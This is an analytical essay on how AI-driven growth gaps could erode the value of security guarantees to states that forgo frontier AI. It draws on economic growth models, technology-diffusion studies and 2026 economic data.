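# AI growth gaps, future military power and the value of security guarantees

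## The argument and the terms it uses

A security guarantee is a promise by one state to defend another against attack. The balance of military power when an attack comes, which may be decades after the signing, limits the value of that promise. Artificial intelligence is a new reason to expect that balance to shift. If the most capable AI systems make economies grow much faster, a state that gives them up in return for protection could face a far stronger enemy in twenty years, with the same treaty still in force.

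Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time and the ability to train them. The argument involves three states. The client gives up frontier AI and receives protection, the protector promises to defend the client, and the rival might attack.

The alliance between the United States and South Korea illustrates these roles, with North Korea as the rival. In their 1953 treaty, each country declares that it would act to meet an armed attack on the other in the Pacific area, according to its own constitutional processes. That wording leaves the United States considerable room to decide how to respond. American troops in South Korea make the promise easier to believe, as do repeated American statements that it extends to nuclear weapons. The purpose is extended deterrence, which means preventing an attack on another state by threatening to fight for it, with nuclear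 weapons if necessary.

In the 1970s, under American pressure, South Korea also shelved a secret nuclear weapons programme and joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), under which most of the world's states renounce nuclear weapons. This is an imperfect precedent for giving up frontier AI in return for protection, because a state can still get rich without nuclear weapons. South Korea went on to outgrow its rival many times over, whereas a state without frontier AI may lose some of the growth that would have paid for every other kind of defence.

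### The chain

Laid out in steps, the argument runs like this:

1. The client agrees to forgo frontier AI, and the protector agrees to defend it.
2. States that keep frontier AI grow faster than the client.
3. The growth gap lasts, because the technology does not spread to the client quickly enough to close it.
4. The richer states turn their extra wealth into military power.
5. The guarantee, with not a word of it altered, buys the client less safety than it did at the start.

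Steps 2, 3 and 4 are empirical claims, and the argument fails if any one of them is false. If AI adds only a little to growth, there is no significant gap. If cheap copies reach the client within a year or two, the gap may close. And if extra wealth does not produce usable arms, or nuclear weapons deter a rich attacker just as well as a poor one, the gap matters little militarily.

Even if all those claims are true, step 5 does not quite follow. The protector is probably among the states that keep frontier AI. If it grows as fast as the rival, the forces backing the guarantee grow along with the forces against it, and the client may be about as safe as before, though relatively poorer. If the rival, like the client, has no frontier AI, the client may even be safer. A growing gap weakens a guarantee only if something else happens too. The rival might gain on the protector, or the protector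 might lose interest in a client that has less and less to offer. The client's fallback, meaning what it can still do for itself if the guarantee fails, might also shrink until any doubt about the guarantee is dangerous.

Aarne and Petrie (2025) give the closest published version of the argument in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, a study of how tamper-resistant AI chips could help states verify agreements. They consider a leading state that keeps developing AI and, in return for other states' consent, promises not to build technology that would undermine their nuclear deterrents. Such a promise is hard to write for technologies that nobody foresees when it is signed. Aarne and Petrie argue that by the time those technologies appear, the lagging state would be at "a massive overall technological and economic disadvantage". It could try to renegotiate,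 perhaps using any nuclear weapons it has as leverage, but from a weaker position. So they think lagging states may prefer to press for limits on the lead itself early, while they still have some leverage.

The leading state in that argument promises restraint, whereas a protector promises to fight, so the reasoning applies only partly to security guarantees. It is relevant to the client's power to reopen the bargain, but it does not establish whether the protector will still be able and willing to defend the client.

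### What the client gives up

"Forgoing frontier AI" can mean not training frontier models, not using them, or using only what others permit. These are very different sacrifices, and treating them as one causes much confusion.

Most states already do not train frontier AI models. Leicht, a fellow at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, counts 193 countries without a frontier developer of their own in *Beware the Permanent Periphery* (2026). In a June 2026 interview with the podcast host Tom Reed, Leicht estimated that changing this would cost a group of allied democracies roughly $500 billion over four years, plus about $100 billion for every six months of delay. A promise not to train would therefore give up an option that most states could hardly have afforded alone. A few states would give up more. South Korea had eight notable AI models in 2025, compared with 59 for the United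 States and 35 for China, according to South Korean government figures cited in Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026).

A post by Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI, argues that a client that does not train its own models might stay economically relevant by buying AI instead. AI creates economic value only in combination with other things, such as factories, physical labour, expert know-how and relationships with suppliers, and most of these are outside the United States. Companies that produce general-purpose technologies often capture only a small fraction of the surplus, and competition between AI companies selling similar products would push prices down. If all this holds, a good part of the gains would go to countries that never trained a model. Forethought presents this as a hope, which could fail if the AI companies kept most of the surplus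 or if the factories moved.

The gap in step 2 also requires that others keep training while the client abstains. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) sets out a draft agreement under which a coalition led by the United States and China would restrict the scale of training and halt dangerous advances, while everyone kept access to current applications. A client that joined would forgo training, but so would its protector and quite possibly its rival.

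Not using frontier AI is a much heavier sacrifice, since the client's companies, laboratories and armed forces would all have to do without it. Leicht describes how a government might drift into this by opting out of development, access negotiations and rapid adoption together. Companies without the best AI would fall behind foreign competitors, much as expensive energy has made some countries' industries uncompetitive. If the government protected them with trade barriers, their customers at home would pay more for worse inputs and need protection too. Leicht thinks the resulting economy could be stable and even keep growing, but more slowly than the rest of the world, and that reopening to foreign competition would become more painful each year.

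A client uses only what others permit, as an episode in 2026 showed. On June 12 the US government ordered the AI company Anthropic to bar all foreign nationals from its two most capable models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the order gave no details of the security concern. Brookings explains that Anthropic could not check nationalities in real time, so it switched the models off for everybody. Less than two weeks before, the company had announced access to Mythos for governments and institutions in fifteen partner countries. The Commerce Department had lifted the restrictions by June 30, according to Miller's *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* (2026).

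Eighteen days without two models is a trivial loss, and Anthropic's other models stayed available, but the episode suggests that a client can't take access for granted. Chatham House, the London foreign-policy institute, describes alignment with one AI superpower as a bet that the superpower will stay willing and able to provide access. Buyers of military hardware already face a somewhat similar risk. Allas (2026), in *AI and sovereignty*, gives the example of Britain's F-35 fighters. Britain owns the aircraft and there is no off switch, but in a serious quarrel Washington could withhold software updates and spare parts, and the fleet would slowly degrade. A client that gets both its defence and its AI from its protector depends on one government's consent for both its safety and its growth.

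The harm from a cut-off depends on what else is available. In *How Middle Powers Can Survive the AI Race*, Winter-Levy (2026) and two colleagues at the Carnegie Endowment use the term "frontier premium" for the gap between the best systems and open-source or other cheap alternatives. If the premium is small, a client that loses the best models can switch to something nearly as good, but if it is large, losing them could set back whole industries. Restrictions on hardware would have a different effect, because even a free model needs chips to run on. Belfield (2025), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, proposes a "Secure Chips Agreement" that would keep the most advanced chips from states that stay outside it. A client might therefore join and accept limits on training to keep its supply.

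The length of abstention also matters. Finke (2026) notes in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* that it remains unclear under which conditions such limits should be relaxed. If others grow at 5 percent a year and the client at 2 percent, they pull ahead by about 9 percent after three years of abstention and by a factor of 2.4 after thirty.

### Absolute and relative gains

None of this requires the client to become poorer. An absolute gain is what a state gains compared with what it would otherwise have had, while a relative gain is what it gains compared with what others gain, and one can be positive when the other is negative.

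In a hypothetical case, a client's and a rival's economies both start at 100. If no country had frontier AI, each would grow at 2 percent a year. If the rival has frontier AI and the client abstains, the rival grows at 5 percent and the client at 2.5 percent, because the client still gets cheaper imports and new medicines from abroad. These rates are invented, only to illustrate the pattern.

| | Client | Rival | Client's economy as a share of the rival's |
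|---|---|---|---|
| Today | 100 | 100 | 100% |
| After 20 years, no frontier AI anywhere | 149 | 149 | 100% |
| After 20 years, only the rival has frontier AI | 164 | 265 | 62% |

With frontier AI, the client ends up about 10 percent richer than it would have been without it. An economist looking only at the client's column would therefore recommend the arrangement, but a defence minister would look at the last column. If both states spend 3 percent of output on their armed forces, they start level, and after twenty years the rival spends 8.0 to the client's 4.9. To match the rival, the client would have to raise its share to nearly 5 percent. Forethought describes an extreme case in which America might produce 99 percent of world output while the citizens of other countries "could be very rich absolutely".

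International relations scholars argued in the 1980s and 1990s over whether states care about the last column. Realists such as Joseph Grieco held that states must worry when a partner gains more, because the partner may later use the difference against them. Institutionalists such as Robert Keohane replied that states mostly pursue their own gains, and that international institutions can help them cooperate to do so. The blog post *'Absolute Gains or Relative Gains' Kind of Misses the Point* (2025) objects that the two camps were arguing about what to assume, which no evidence could settle. It prefers the view of the political scientist Robert Powell that concern about relative gains results from the security environment and varies with it. That seems right for the present case. Belgium does not worry about Dutch growth rates, but the client in the table has cause to worry if the state at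 265 might one day attack it and if a lack of money is what holds that state back.

Several 2026 publications treat the worry as a practical one. In the OpenAI paper *AI and International Security*, Pruet, Makanju and colleagues (2026) warn that some nations could fall ever further behind technologically and "risk military irrelevancy" unless states reach some kind of international agreement. Their warning applies if AI that accelerates science requires far more resources than anyone has yet invested, so that only the United States and perhaps China can build it. (OpenAI sells the technology whose importance is in question.) Brookings warns that dependence on American or Chinese AI could leave countries' formal sovereignty "superficially intact" while they lose practical control. Leicht expects countries that try to go their own way to do acceptably in absolute terms but slide toward irrelevance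 in relative terms.

These authors write mainly about states that fall behind or become dependent, and none describes a client state that gives up frontier AI in exchange for a treaty. But a similar trade does appear in their work as a threat. Brookings expects that Washington might use its security relationships to discourage allies from joining an independent AI effort. Leicht told Reed that the United States could respond to a European frontier project by cutting intelligence cooperation or support related to Ukraine. In these scenarios, allies would give up frontier AI to keep the protection they already have, not to gain new protection.

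## How much faster AI could make an economy grow

Output per person in rich countries has long grown by about 2 percent a year. Forecasts of AI's effect range from an extra tenth of a percentage point of growth to total growth of 30 percent a year or more. They vary this much mostly because forecasters disagree about how much of people's current work AI will take over.

### Why growth might speed up

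Companies and governments can spend part of an economy's output on capital, meaning machines, buildings and software. They can't add workers in the same way, because a country's workforce grows only as fast as births, immigration and retirement allow. So extra capital brings diminishing returns. A workshop with nine machinists, for example, gains little from a tenth lathe.

AI that could do a worker's whole job would loosen that limit. Firms would invest part of their output in chips, power plants and robots, which would do the work of extra people. Output would rise, leaving more to invest the following year. Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), then at the research group Epoch AI, reviewed the arguments about this loop in *Explosive Growth from AI Automation*. They point out that population growth once drove a similar loop. More output supported more people, who had more ideas, and growth slowly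 accelerated until about 1900, when rising wealth stopped increasing the population in that way.

The speed of the new loop depends on the cost of an AI worker. In the simplest model that Erdil and Besiroglu use, technology does not improve and only the numbers of machines and AI workers grow. Output then grows by more than 30 percent a year if an AI worker costs less than $150,000 × s^(10/7), where s is the share of output that the economy invests. They put the cost at about $15,000, based on a best guess at how much computation a human brain performs and the price of computing hardware in 2023. At that cost, the economy would need to invest at least 20 percent of its output to grow that fast, which is in line with past saving rates in Western countries. But some estimates of the brain's computation are ten times higher. An AI worker would then cost $150,000, and the economy would have to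 invest all of its output. The calculation also leaves out the cost of robot bodies, and Erdil and Besiroglu do not strongly endorse it.

Growth speeds up more if AI also does research. New ideas get harder to find, and on the estimate that Erdil and Besiroglu use, doubling research effort eventually raises productivity by only about a quarter. But suppose output doubles and the economy doubles its machines, AI workers and research in response. The extra machines and AI workers should roughly double output again, and better technology adds a quarter on top. Output therefore more than doubles, which allows an even larger increase in machines, AI workers and research the next time. The growth rate itself keeps rising, which is called superexponential growth. This still happens if doubling the machines and AI workers raises output by anything over 60 percent.

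MacAskill and Moorhouse, in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), argue that within a decade AI could begin to speed up technological progress sharply. Total research effort grows by less than 5 percent a year, while they estimate that the cognitive labour of AI systems grows more than 500 times as fast as that of humans. Once AI systems do about as much cognitive labour as humans, MacAskill and Moorhouse expect a century of technological progress in under ten years. Progress would be much faster in mathematics than in drug development, which depends on slow experiments. If output kept pace with technology, the economy would grow by about 22 percent a year, achieving a century of 2 percent annual growth in a decade. Output would probably lag at first, because building factories takes time.

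### The tasks model

All of this supposes AI that can do nearly everything. For the partial case, economists divide production into tasks. In *Occupational Tasks, Automation, and Economic Growth* (2025), as in most such models, a task goes to machines once they do it more cheaply than people. Call the automated share of tasks f. In the simplest version, which Philippe Aghion and two co-authors applied to AI in 2018, output is

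Y = A × K^f × L^(1−f)

where K is capital, L is labour and A is the level of technology. (The full formula has another constant, which depends on f.) If the economy invests a steady share of its output, capital ends up growing at the same rate as output. The long-run growth rate is then the growth rate of A divided by (1 − f), plus the growth rate of the workforce. With technology improving by 1 percent a year and a constant workforce, that gives:

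| Share of tasks automated (f) | Long-run growth per year |
|---|---|
| 50% | 2% |
| 75% | 4% |
| 90% | 10% |
| 95% | 20% |

Most of the extra growth comes in the later stages of automation. Automating the tasks between 50 and 75 percent adds two percentage points to growth, while automating those between 90 and 95 percent adds ten. When all tasks are automated, labour drops out of the formula, and growth depends on how much the economy invests and how productive its machines are.

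This version is optimistic because it assumes that plenty in one task can fairly easily make up for scarcity in another. Often it can't, and a hospital with unlimited free diagnoses still needs nurses. When tasks depend on each other like this, the work people still have to do limits output. Partial automation then raises output, after which growth falls back towards its old rate.

Output could still increase enormously. Erdil and Besiroglu calculate the upper limit by assuming that machines perform the automated tasks in unlimited quantity. (In their paper, f is the share of tasks *not* automated; here it is the share that is.) The result depends on the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily one input can replace another. Estimates for capital and labour in the United States range from about 0.45 to 0.87. At 0.5, automating 90 percent of tasks could multiply output by 100.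 At one third, which is below the usual range, automating 90 percent could multiply it by 32, and automating 75 percent by 8.

The difference between a one-time rise in output and permanently faster growth may not matter much for a security guarantee. A hundredfold rise over twenty years means growth of 26 percent a year, and the same rise over forty years means 12 percent.

### Where the forecasts differ

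Forecasters who expect small gains start from what AI can do now. They estimate the share of work that AI can help with and multiply it by the saving on each task. The economist Daron Acemoglu calculated this way that AI would raise productivity by at most 0.66 percent in total over ten years, according to *AI's Economic Winners* from the Council on Foreign Relations (CFR), an American think tank. *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (2026) converts his GDP figures into a gain of about 0.12 percent a year. The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, is more hopeful and thinks AI could add 0.2 to 0.6 percentage points to annual productivity growth if people use it more widely and intensively, according to Xinhua's *Global economic growth projected at 3.2 pct in 2026* (2026).

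A similar method gives a far higher estimate if models keep improving. *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity* (2025) keeps Acemoglu's framework but takes the savings from experiments on consulting, data analysis and management tasks, in which each year of progress in frontier models cut the time a task took by 8 percent. This implies about 20 percent more productivity over a decade, or 1.8 percent a year. Anthropic also estimated 1.8 percentage points a year by extrapolating from how people use its Claude models, without assuming any improvement on the models of late 2025.

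*The Revolution of Artificial Intelligence*, a White House paper from April 2026, lists estimates of how much AI could raise the level of GDP, ranging from about 1 percent to 45 percent, mostly after ten years. The highest estimate comes from a Bank for International Settlements paper and amounts to nearly 4 percent a year. That estimate assumes that AI affects every sector at least somewhat.

In all these estimates, there is still some work that only people can do. Estimates for full automation are much higher. *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* includes one scenario in which growth rises from 2 to 18 percent a year, and another, based on the work of former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner, in which it reaches 30 percent or more by the end of this decade. In a 2001 model by the economist Robin Hanson, growth reaches 40 percent according to Erdil and Besiroglu,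 or 45 percent according to the White House, because output ends up growing about as fast as computing capacity.

So the forecasters are mostly answering different questions. Acemoglu's figure is a reasonable guide for someone who thinks AI will remain an office tool, but not for someone who expects it to replace most workers, since the figure leaves that case out. The White House also largely excludes AI that can do everything from its analysis, though it agrees that such AI would bring explosive growth.

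### Objections to explosive growth

Erdil and Besiroglu count growth as explosive when world output in a year is more than 30 percent above its previous peak. Assuming AI that can do most or all human work, they judged each of nine objections unlikely or very unlikely to prevent this on its own, and thought explosive growth this century about as likely as not. But 30 percent is a very high threshold, so an objection can rule out explosive growth and still leave growth of 10 percent a year, which would be more than enough to upset a military balance.

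One of the better objections to explosive growth is that physical work may be automated slowly. AI might master accountancy decades before it can do plumbing, and the gains would arrive too gradually to count as an explosion. Erdil and Besiroglu give the example of a 10,000-fold rise in output spread over 80 years, which is still about 12 percent a year. They think the longest plausible delay is 30 to 40 years, and that growth would then surge at the end, because automating the last tasks removes the last bottlenecks.

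*Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* (2025) has since quantified the objection. Moravec's paradox is the observation that reasoning is often easier to automate than movement. In the paper's example of a two-task economy, the physical task needs ten million times as much computation as the cognitive one. Machines take over the cognitive task after about 11.5 years and the physical task after about 92. But computing capacity in the example grows by only about 22 percent a year. If it doubled every year, machines would take over the physical task after 27 years. MacAskill and Moorhouse report that the computation used in the largest training runs has grown about 4.5-fold a year since 2010, so even doubling may be too cautious an assumption, at least for a while.

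Erdil and Besiroglu accept that land, energy and other resources will eventually stop growth, but doubt that this would happen soon. Humanity uses about a thousandth as much energy as the Earth receives from the sun, and built-up land covers about 1.5 percent of habitable land. That leaves room for output to rise roughly a hundredfold even with no gains in efficiency, which would take almost eighteen years at 30 percent a year. The speed of construction could be a tighter limit. China sustained growth of around 10 percent a year while it was catching up, with a peak of about 15 percent. Explosive growth of 30 percent would be twice that peak and seems to have no precedent.

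Regulation could also hold AI back. Erdil and Besiroglu expect it to work like nuclear arms control, which has some effect but doesn't stop everyone, because the economic and military rewards for breaking the rules would be so large. They cite England's bans on exporting industrial machinery and on the emigration of skilled workers, which smugglers evaded from the 1780s to the 1840s. Regulation has to hold almost everywhere to prevent explosive growth worldwide. If it holds in only some countries, it helps create a growth gap, and a client that has agreed to give up frontier AI is an extreme case.

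Some of the remaining objections are that people will keep doing part of the work. Businesses may not trust AI with important decisions, or customers may insist on human teachers and therapists, much as audiences still pay to watch humans play chess. Even if a quarter of tasks were reserved for people and the elasticity were low, output could still rise about eightfold. Erdil and Besiroglu add that energy use, chip production and military strength might still grow explosively even if human tastes held back measured output. A defence ministry would care more about those than about GDP.

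Another objection is that electricity, cars and computers did not lift growth above its 2 percent trend. None of those technologies could replace labour in general, but this answers the objection only if AI can do so, in workshops and on building sites as well as in offices.

### Growth in 2026

So far the large economies are growing at ordinary rates. American output rose at an annual rate of 4.3 percent in the third quarter of 2026, after 2.2 percent in the second, according to the Bureau of Economic Analysis' *GDP (Second Estimate) and Corporate Profits, 3rd Quarter 2026* (2026). Growth has averaged 3.1 percent since 1947. Chinn (2026), in *Upward Revision in GDP, "Core GDP"*, cites an estimate of 2.9 percent for the fourth quarter.

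For the other large economies, the OECD's spring forecasts for 2026 growth were 4.4 percent for China and 0.9 percent for Japan (Jiji Press, *OECD Keeps 2026 Global Growth Forecast at 2.9 Pct*, 2026), and 0.8 percent for the euro area (China Daily). In December the OECD raised its global growth forecast to 3.2 percent, partly because of the boom in AI investment.

AI's visible contribution to these figures is mostly spending. American investment in information processing equipment rose 37.4 percent in the third quarter, compared with 12.7 percent for business investment overall, according to the first estimate, reported by the Associated Press in *US economy grows at brisk 3.4% pace in third quarter* (Wiseman, 2026). The White House calculates that AI investment added 1.3 percent, at an annual rate, to GDP in the first half of 2025.

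Statisticians count a data centre as output when it is built, whether or not it ever earns anything. Spending on data centres stops adding to growth once it levels off, even at a very high level. American companies also imported a lot of the equipment, so the spending added less to GDP than the investment figures suggest, as James Hamilton notes in Econbrowser's *U.S. GDP grows more in Q3* (2026). The White House says its 1.3 percent seems to rule out the lowest estimates of AI's effect. That looks like a mistake, because those estimates cover a decade or so, and a construction boom can end well before that.

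Productivity is a better guide to whether a gap will last. Output per hour in American business rose at an annual rate of 3.6 percent in the third quarter, but by only 0.3 percent in manufacturing, according to Newsroom America's *US Productivity Rises 3.6% in Third Quarter of 2026* (2026). Quarterly figures vary a lot. Over the whole year the rise was 2.1 percent, according to the title of the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent*.

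It is unclear how much of that is due to AI. Jerome Powell, then chair of the Federal Reserve, said in March 2026 that American productivity growth had picked up four or five years earlier for other reasons, and that the effects of generative AI had hardly begun to show. CFR cites a European Central Bank survey of more than 5,000 firms in late 2025, in which 27 percent did not use AI and only 7 percent used it significantly. The OECD finds that most firms with AI have not yet reorganised their work around it.

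The gains may still come. The White House points out that many of the productivity gains of the 1990s came from technology that firms had bought in the 1970s and 1980s. Data centres are the first half of the growth loop, since AI workers run on their chips. The second half, in which those workers raise output enough to pay for many more, has yet to appear in the national figures.

### Twenty years of compounding

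Suppose two economies start out the same size and one of them grows at 2 percent a year. The table shows what happens if the other grows faster.

| Growth of the faster economy | Its size relative to the slower one after 20 years | Time for the ratio to double |
|---|---|---|
| 2.5% | 1.1 times | 142 years |
| 4% | 1.5 times | 36 years |
| 10% | 4.5 times | 9 years |
| 18% | 18 times | 5 years |
| 30% | 128 times | 3 years |

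The growth gap in the first row would make no difference to anyone's security. If only one country got the benefit of AI, the OECD's range implies that its economy would be 4 to 12 percent ahead after twenty years. Ordinary differences in growth between countries produce much bigger leads. At the rates forecast for 2026, China's economy would double relative to Japan's in twenty years, even if AI added nothing to the difference.

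A lead of 1.5 times could matter between two closely matched neighbours with no protector involved, though the slower one could make up for it by raising the share of its income it spends on defence by half. At 4.5 times that remedy is largely impractical, since a country that spends 3 percent of its output on defence would need to spend 13.6 percent to keep up. At 18 times it would need to spend more than half. So the gaps that should worry a client begin somewhere between 4 and 10 percent growth, which is above nearly all the forecasts for AI that assists human workers and well below those for full automation. Even then, a protector that keeps pace with the rival could make up for the client's weakness.

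These figures depend heavily on when the faster growth starts. If growth of 18 percent began only in the eleventh year, the faster economy would be 4.3 times as large after twenty years instead of 18 times. A client that compared the two economies after ten years would find them the same size.

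## Whether a state without frontier AI falls behind for good

A country that grows faster for twenty years ends up far ahead, but others can usually copy what made it rich. The client therefore falls behind for good only if it can't copy the leader or does so too late.

### One country against the rest of the world

Tom Davidson explores how that could happen in Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025), a post he calls speculative and tentative. He starts from superexponential growth, in which the growth rate itself keeps rising. In his simplest model, an economy's output after t years is

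Y(t) = Y0 / (1 − kY0t)

where Y0 is its output at the start and k is a constant that is the same for every country. The growth rate at any moment is k times output, so an economy that is twice as large grows twice as fast. Suppose one economy starts at 100 and another at 50, and the larger one initially grows at 4 percent a year.

| Year | Larger economy | Its growth rate | Smaller economy | Its growth rate | Ratio |
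|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 4% | 50 | 2% | 2 |
| 10 | 167 | 6.7% | 63 | 2.5% | 2.7 |
| 20 | 500 | 20% | 83 | 3.3% | 6 |
| 24 | 2,500 | 100% | 96 | 3.8% | 26 |

If both had grown at the same steady rate, the ratio would still be 2. The formula gives infinite output for the larger economy in year 25, so it can't hold for long, but it only has to hold until the leader produces nearly everything. Davidson thinks output would have to double every couple of years for the leader to reach that point, and that very advanced technology might allow output to double in weeks.

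Davidson then raises four objections to his own argument. One is that countries benefit from what their trading partners make and invent, so a country's growth depends on the size of its whole trading bloc. The United States produces about a quarter of world output. If it didn't trade with other countries, they could form a bloc with the remaining three quarters and outgrow it. A country or bloc therefore needs more than half of world output to outgrow the rest. Davidson thinks AI could push the American share past half. Britain's share of world output rose eightfold during the industrial revolution, and he estimates that a similar rise would give the United States about 70 percent. (The eightfold rise must apply to the ratio of American output to everyone else's, which would go from 1:3 to 8:3, because eight times a quarter is more than total world output.) The United States and its allies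 together already produce more than half.

Another objection is that no country makes everything it needs. Without the Dutch company ASML, for example, the United States would have to rediscover how to build the machines that print advanced chips. Davidson replies that the leader could cut off trade and still keep its lead. If it had more than half of world output and every country's output fell by two thirds, it would still have more than half. With output doubling every year, it would recover in under two years. It could also cut its ties gradually, or threaten to cut them to get better terms. But this reply assumes that every country loses the same share of its output. If the leader started with 60 percent of world output and lost two thirds of its own, while the others lost only one third because they still had ASML and most of the world's factories, its share would fall to 43 percent,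 which is less than half.

Davidson finds diffusion the most convincing objection. Followers can copy technologies that the leader had to discover. The Chinese company DeepSeek built its R1 model by copying and improving on American training techniques. OpenAI made its o1 model much easier to reproduce just by announcing it with a graph of how its performance rose with more computing. Foreign companies can train their models on the outputs of any AI that is for sale and take apart any robot they can buy. American AI companies would also earn a great deal by helping foreign factories build new machines. Many of the first advanced robots would then be abroad and build the next generation there.

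Davidson concludes that the leading AI country could probably outgrow the rest of the world, but only with a concerted effort to keep AI from spreading to other countries, and he is unsure whether it would make one. Its government would have to stop its own companies from making very profitable sales. He thinks a coalition of the United States and its allies is the most likely to try, extending today's export controls on AI chips so that it outgrows authoritarian states. A small group that had seized power in the United States might also try.

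The remaining objection is that a bloc that outgrows its rivals sets a precedent for some of its members to do the same to the others. Imagine 100 people with equal shares of the economy. Fifty-one of them form a bloc and outgrow the other 49. Then 26 of the 51 can outgrow the other 25, and so on. Anyone who foresees this may prefer not to form the first bloc. Davidson replies that a shared ideology could hold a bloc together, or that its members could use AI to make binding promises not to split. He adds that a single country has less to fear, since its government can stop a region from breaking away. That offers little reassurance to a client state, which might help its protector outgrow a rival and then be outgrown itself.

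Even a leader that succeeded might not stay ahead. Davidson expects it would eventually reach the limits of technology and stop growing, and the others would then catch up. To make its lead permanent, it would have to take something others cannot copy. He suggests the resources of the solar system, since less than a billionth of the sun's energy reaches the Earth. A country with 90 percent of world output could claim 90 percent of those resources and keep them. That may be possible one day, but it is a remote concern for a client deciding whether to sign a treaty.

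The threshold of half of world output does not protect the client either, because a rival can become dangerous by outgrowing only the client. A rival that uses AI can do that from a much smaller base if the client does not use it. Every country in Davidson's equation has AI, so the equation does not cover a client that does not use it.

### A fixed delay and a growing gap

A large gap can also open even if no one blocks access to AI. *The Staggering Welfare Consequences of Catch-Up Growth After AI* (2026), a post by the philanthropic funder Coefficient Giving, describes a scenario in which poor countries get the full benefit of AI, but later. It compares them to a cyclist riding thirty seconds behind the leader. When the leader reaches a downhill stretch and speeds up, the distance between the two grows, though the time gap is still thirty seconds. The post calls the period when growth is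 accelerating in the leading economies the "detachment window".

Latham-Proença (2026), in *Catch-up growth after AI*, gives the mathematics. In the central case, machines take over all the remaining human tasks in the leading economies over 15 years, slowly at first, then quickly, then slowly again. Growth there rises from 2 to 18 percent a year. The poorer economies follow the same path ten years later. To isolate the effect of the delay, Latham-Proença compares a poor economy with an identical one that adopts AI immediately. The ratio between their incomes eventually reaches

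e^(B × D)

where B is the extra growth from AI and D is the delay in years. With 16 percentage points of extra growth and a ten-year delay, that is e^1.6, or 4.95. The gap widens for 25 years, until the slower economy also receives the whole boost. From then on they grow at the same rate, and nothing in the model closes the gap.

The result depends heavily on how far automation goes. If machines take over three quarters of the remaining tasks, growth reaches 12.1 percent, and the same formula gives a ratio of about 2.7. If they take over half, growth reaches 7.7 percent and the ratio is about 1.8. The 18 percent figure is a model result rather than a forecast. In the model, by the economists Anton Korinek and Donghyun Suh, a fully automated economy invests 56 percent of its output.

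Coefficient Giving answers some objections better than others. Some economists expect AI to add only tenths of a percentage point to growth, and it replies that believers in AI have a better record over the past five years. But they earned that record by predicting what AI could do, not GDP. Coefficient Giving also concedes that if AI automates only office work, and robots don't take over physical work, the takeoff ends early and the post's main point becomes much less important.

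Rasmus Andersen, who commented on a draft, thought the model was too optimistic about the followers. Mali's income per person was about a fifth of Britain's in 1800 and is about a twenty-fifth today. Andersen also points out that the countries that did catch up began by exporting goods made with low-wage labor, which robots may replace. Coefficient Giving agrees that it is probably too optimistic to assume that every follower catches up.

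People who expect more from AI object that it could speed up its own spread, for example by doing the work of chemical engineers that a Nigerian plant can't find. The post argues that this would be welcome but probably wouldn't make up for expensive machines and costly credit. Trade is also unlikely to close the gap, according to the post, because automated factories in rich countries would compete with low-wage ones, leaving poor countries mainly with minerals, energy and tourism to sell. Another objection is that strict regulation could hold rich countries back while others caught up. The post argues that rich countries would have to regulate AI out of their economies almost completely for this to happen, which competition among the United States, China and Europe makes unlikely. A client that agrees not to use frontier AI would be accepting nearly the same restriction on its own economy.

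The post describes several possible futures after the window. If growth stays high everywhere, the gap remains at about five times, and if growth keeps accelerating, the gap keeps widening. The gap would close if poor countries began to grow faster than rich ones, which would require growth to come from ideas that anyone can copy rather than from expensive machines. It would also close if the boost from AI was temporary, since the followers would still be growing fast after the leaders had slowed. Suppose AI adds 16 percentage points to growth for only 15 years, and the follower gets the same boost ten years late. The gap reaches five times in year 10, stays there until year 15 and disappears by year 25. Economists would call that gap temporary, but a rival in the lead would have had an enormous advantage for more than a decade.

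The model covers 5.4 billion people in low- and middle-income countries outside China, but the likely clients for security guarantees are rich countries, and the delay in adopting AI comes largely from low wages and expensive machines. In the post's example, a robot that costs $50,000 a year saves money in Seattle, where the worker it replaces costs $65,000, but not in Lilongwe, the capital of Malawi, where a worker costs $2,000. Latham-Proença calculates that if machines are a tenth as competitive with workers in a poor country as in a leading one, and machine costs halve every three years, the delay is about ten years. If they were half as competitive, the delay would be three years, and for a country with American wages, credit and electricity it would be close to zero. Japan or Germany would therefore have little reason to adopt AI late unless a treaty required it. The formula for the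 gap applies whatever causes the delay.

### How quickly technology has spread

The ten-year delay is based mainly on *If Technology Has Arrived Everywhere, Why Has Income Diverged?* (Comin and Mestieri, 2017), which tracked 25 technologies in 139 countries over two centuries. The paper estimated how long each technology took to reach a country after its invention, and how intensively the country then used it. The average lag fell from 130 years for mechanised spindles to 47 for electricity and 6 for the internet, and poor countries' lags have shrunk faster than rich ones'.

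A country can have a technology and still get little out of it. Non-Western countries on average use a technology about half as intensively as Western ones, and the difference is larger for recent inventions. Average income in Western countries was 1.9 times that in the rest of the world in 1820 and 7.2 times in 2000. Comin and Mestieri attribute about three quarters of this widening to differences in how technologies spread. Generative AI had users in virtually every country within days of ChatGPT's release, according to the *World Intellectual Property Report 2026* from WIPO, the United Nations agency for intellectual property. But this near-zero arrival lag doesn't tell us much about the effect on output.

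The difference in use now shows signs of narrowing. Fink, Menéndez and Raffo (2026), in *How Do New Technologies Diffuse?*, extended the data to 31 technologies and found that developing countries use 4G mobile networks 35 percent more intensively than advanced ones. But the underlying data count everyone a network covers, whether or not they use it, and the 4G estimate includes only 32 countries. For personal computers and the internet, which are probably closer to AI at work, use in developing countries is still about 50 and 44 percent of the level in advanced economies.

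This history is encouraging for most of the likely clients. Comin and Mestieri count Japan, Australia and most of western Europe as Western, and these countries have generally been among the early and heavy users of new technologies. WIPO finds that only a few innovation leaders can quickly build on foreign breakthroughs, and that the United States, western Europe and Japan dominate international flows of technical knowledge.

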